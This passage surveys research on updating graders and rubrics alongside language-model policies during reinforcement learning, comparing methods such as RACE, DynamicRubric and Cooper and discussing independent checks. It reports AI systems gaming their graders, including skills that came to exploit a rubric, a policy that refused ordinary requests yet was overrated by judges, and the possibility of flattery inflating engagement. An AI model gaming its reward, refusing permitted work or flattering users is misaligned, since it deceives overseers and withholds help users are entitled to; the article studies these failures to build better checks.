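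With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the policy trained with an updated grader won 67.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests. The policy trained with static rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model won 58.5%, the one trained with a frozen 27-billion-parameter reward model won 50.6%, and the untrained policy won 38.5%. The order was the same on three other benchmarks, and the researchers report consistent gains when GPT-4.1 was the judge. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of updating, because the static rubric writer also had no training for the job and never saw the answers.

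A smaller experiment tests this more directly. After one full cycle, the researchers trained the improved policy further with either the existing rubric writer or one they had updated on that policy's answers. The updated rubric writer produced larger gains on all four benchmarks. It had also received more training, which might have helped regardless of which policy's answers it learned from. To check this, they gave another copy of the rubric writer extra training on the original policy's answers, and it sometimes became worse at ranking answers. They don't report training a policy with that copy, but the result makes it less likely that extra training alone explains the difference.

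### Updating only when the scores stop separating

Co-evolution, in which the policy and its grader are both updated during training, usually follows a fixed schedule. *EvoLM* alternates between training the policy to answer and training it to write rubrics, and the policy gained about one point compared with learning one after the other. Chen, Jiang and colleagues reproduced this schedule in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (October 2026) and counted how often all eight answers to a prompt received identical scores. The share was 32% at step 200, stayed between 27% and 29% until step 800, and then rose to 44% at step 1,000. The rubrics were changing throughout, so updating them on a schedule didn't prevent saturation.

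The paper's own method, RACE, uses the same shared Qwen3-8B as policy and rubric writer and the same frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B. When a group of answers gets nearly equal scores, RACE first checks why. If the answers are nearly the same, there is nothing to separate, and policy training skips the group. If they differ, the rubric has failed, and RACE stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the rubric writer. Rubric training begins when high, uniform scores persist over many prompts and ends when it no longer brings improvement. Under RACE, about a quarter of the groups still had identical scores, but the share didn't keep growing.

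After 500 policy updates, the RACE policy averaged 73.0% over eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. The reproduced *EvoLM* averaged 71.3%, and the best of four static rubric methods averaged 71.1%. Two other co-evolution methods scored below that static method, at 70.8% and 68.6%. As in the role-play experiment, some updated graders did worse than frozen ones.

The 1.9-point lead over the best static rubrics may also have more than one source. When the researchers let the policy learn from every group again but kept the targeted rubric training, the average fell to 70.8%. Much of the improvement therefore depends on choosing which groups the policy learns from. Engineers could also do this with a static rubric, but the ablations don't include that combination.

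The four systems hold different parts still:

| System | What changes during training | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Weights of the reward model | Reference answers; the rule that compares answers |
| EvoRS | Criteria, scoring method and the way scores combine | The scoring model (no updates described) |
| DynamicRubric | Weights of the rubric writer, and so the criteria | The verifier; the ranked answers |
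| RACE | Weights shared by the policy and the rubric writer | The judge |

### Shared errors

The main objection to updating the grader is that a policy and a grader that learn from each other may settle on the same shortcuts. RACE shows how this could happen. When the rubric writer practises on a stored pair of answers, its reward is the new rubric's margin between them divided by the old rubric's margin. The divisor is never less than 0.05, and the reward is limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the old rubric scored answer A above answer B by 0.02. A new rubric that puts A ahead by 0.05 earns 1, and one that puts B ahead by 0.05 earns −1. If B was the better answer, the rubric that corrects the mistake gets the lowest possible reward.

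If the old rubric gave both answers exactly the same score, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which one counts as better, and the rubric writer is trained to justify that choice. The method can still work if the old rubric is right about close pairs more often than not. RACE's rubrics ranked answers better than *EvoLM*'s on *RewardBench 2*, by 49.2% to 46.0%. But the loop has no step that would correct a mistake the old rubric makes consistently.

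Supporters of updating reply that the better systems learn from something outside the training loop. Cooper's reference answers are the clearest example, because the policy can't influence them. The ranked answers in DynamicRubric are a weaker example, because they come from Nectar, a public dataset ranked by GPT-4. If GPT-4 and the policy shared a preference, it would pass into the criteria uncorrected.

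The ranked answers also made less difference than the argument suggests. *DynamicRubric* reports an average accuracy of 58.1% for the full rubric writer on six preference benchmarks. Removing the ranked answers lowered this to 56.9%, and removing the reward for separating answers lowered it to 52.7%. Over that amount of training, a rubric writer with no outside guidance mostly found sensible distinctions. However, the objection concerns errors that build up over many cycles, which such a test wouldn't show.

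### The costs of a moving grader

Once the grader changes, its new scores are not comparable with its old ones. Cooper's average reward stayed near 0.5 while the policy improved, so the reward curve did not show the progress. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that searches for better AI agents and replaces their evaluators along the way. The system discards the records of each evaluator it replaces, and its measured performance drops at every replacement and then climbs again.

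Engineers can make scores comparable again by scoring a fixed set of old outputs with each new version of the grader. If the old grader gave those outputs 0.8, the new one gives them 0.6, and the policy's latest outputs score 0.7 with the new grader, then the policy has gained 0.1 even though its score appears to have fallen from 0.8 to 0.7. EvoRS already scores stored answers with both the old and the revised program before it adopts a revision. A change of scale doesn't harm the policy's updates as long as a single version grades the whole group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

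Re-scoring only works if both versions of the grader measure the same thing, and an update can change what the grader measures. DynamicRubric rewards criteria that distinguish between the current answers. Once every answer is polite, the rubric writer gets no reward for including a politeness criterion and may drop it. The policy may then become less polite if that raises its score on the remaining criteria, until enough answers are rude for a politeness criterion to be useful again. The reward for matching the ranked answers may slow this, but only where politeness affected the rankings.

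*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* deliberately changes its standard by replacing its evaluators. In a search with fixed evaluators, a reviewer of scientific papers accepted AI-generated papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this preference, after each replacement the system collects the AI-generated papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. Acceptance rates became similar, and the reviewer still agreed with the known outcomes 80% of the time. But equal rates are right only if the two kinds of paper are equally good. The reward could also lead reviewers to reject good AI-generated papers, and someone has to decide when the correction has gone far enough.

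Updating also takes compute. Pooling preferences over several rounds makes each new reward model take longer to train than the last, and restarting the policy throws away the previous round's training. Cooper trains two models and runs a third to write wrong answers. An updated grader can still use less compute than a frozen one, because a small updated grader may replace a much larger model. *DynamicRubric* reports a lower overhead than its largest frozen competitors, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* found a better grader of mathematical proofs with a third of the search compute of its fixed-evaluator baseline.

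### Who measures the improvement

EvoRS and DynamicRubric both rely on language models to judge whether their policies improved. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges, however, the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all overrated a policy that refused ordinary requests. Updating the grader along with the policy could still lead the policy to answers that language models in general overrate. Using more judges helps if they make different mistakes, and EvoRS's three judges come from different developers. Its hidden audit also checks for specific faults instead of judging which answer is better.

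Results on questions with known answers avoid the problem. RACE's benchmarks are mostly of this kind, and the DynamicRubric policies also improved on mathematics, science and coding, although they were trained for open-ended requests. These results make it unlikely that the policies learned only to score well with a judge. They don't show that the policies improved at open-ended tasks such as writing letters or giving advice, which the rubrics were meant to improve.

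WeChat tested a model trained with DynamicRubric against its previous production model for answering search queries. *DynamicRubric* reports significant increases in searches, time spent and positive behaviour by users, but WeChat keeps the size of the increases confidential. WeChat adopted the model for all these requests, tens of millions a day. People may spend more time with an assistant because it is useful or because it flatters them. The test also compared two whole production models, so it can't show what updating the grader contributed.

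### What an outside check needs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, build a check into a system that updates both its agents' skills and the metric that scores them. The system can create, revise or retire skills. It doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it faces the same difficulty. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. An evolutionary search selects combinations that agree with ten reference items and with the consensus over unlabelled outputs. A separate set of reference items, the held-out anchor, serves only to audit the result.

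The researchers compared the evolved metric with a correct metric, or the best available rubric, by using each to guide the same system. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric produced 88% to 110% as much improvement. Without the anchor-based safeguards, it degenerated into a detector that detected nothing useful. Even with the safeguards, the skills came to exploit the rubric in report writing. After an independent judge detected this, the researchers added another detector to the metric to fix it. A different judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

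The check worked partly because the process that revised the metric had no access to the check. An updated grader can learn to match any standard it trains on, including the standard's faults. The ranked answers in DynamicRubric and the reference answers in Cooper guide the grader, so agreement with them cannot independently show that the grader is right. The Qwen Team's updated monitor is not an independent check either, because it both penalises shortcuts and counts them.

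A hidden test set becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it to choose between graders. Suppose they test 20 versions of a grader on 100 hidden items and keep the one that scores highest. If every version has a true accuracy of 80% and they err independently, the best will score about 87% by luck. Each such choice also leaks a little information about the hidden items into the grader. Engineers can use one hidden set to choose between versions and keep another for the final measurement.

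A check also needs enough items, including new ones. A grader that agrees with the labels on all ten items could still be wrong about a quarter of the time, since a grader with 74% accuracy has about a 5% chance of doing so ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). With 100 items, a grader that is right 90% of the time will usually score between 84% and 96%, so a five-point decline could pass unnoticed. With 1,000 items, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. Labels on old outputs can't reveal a trick that the policy learned last week, as Cooper's steady benchmark accuracy illustrates. Somebody has to keep labelling a sample of the policy's current outputs by a method that doesn't share the grader's weaknesses, such as running the program, looking up the fact or asking an expert who hasn't seen the score.
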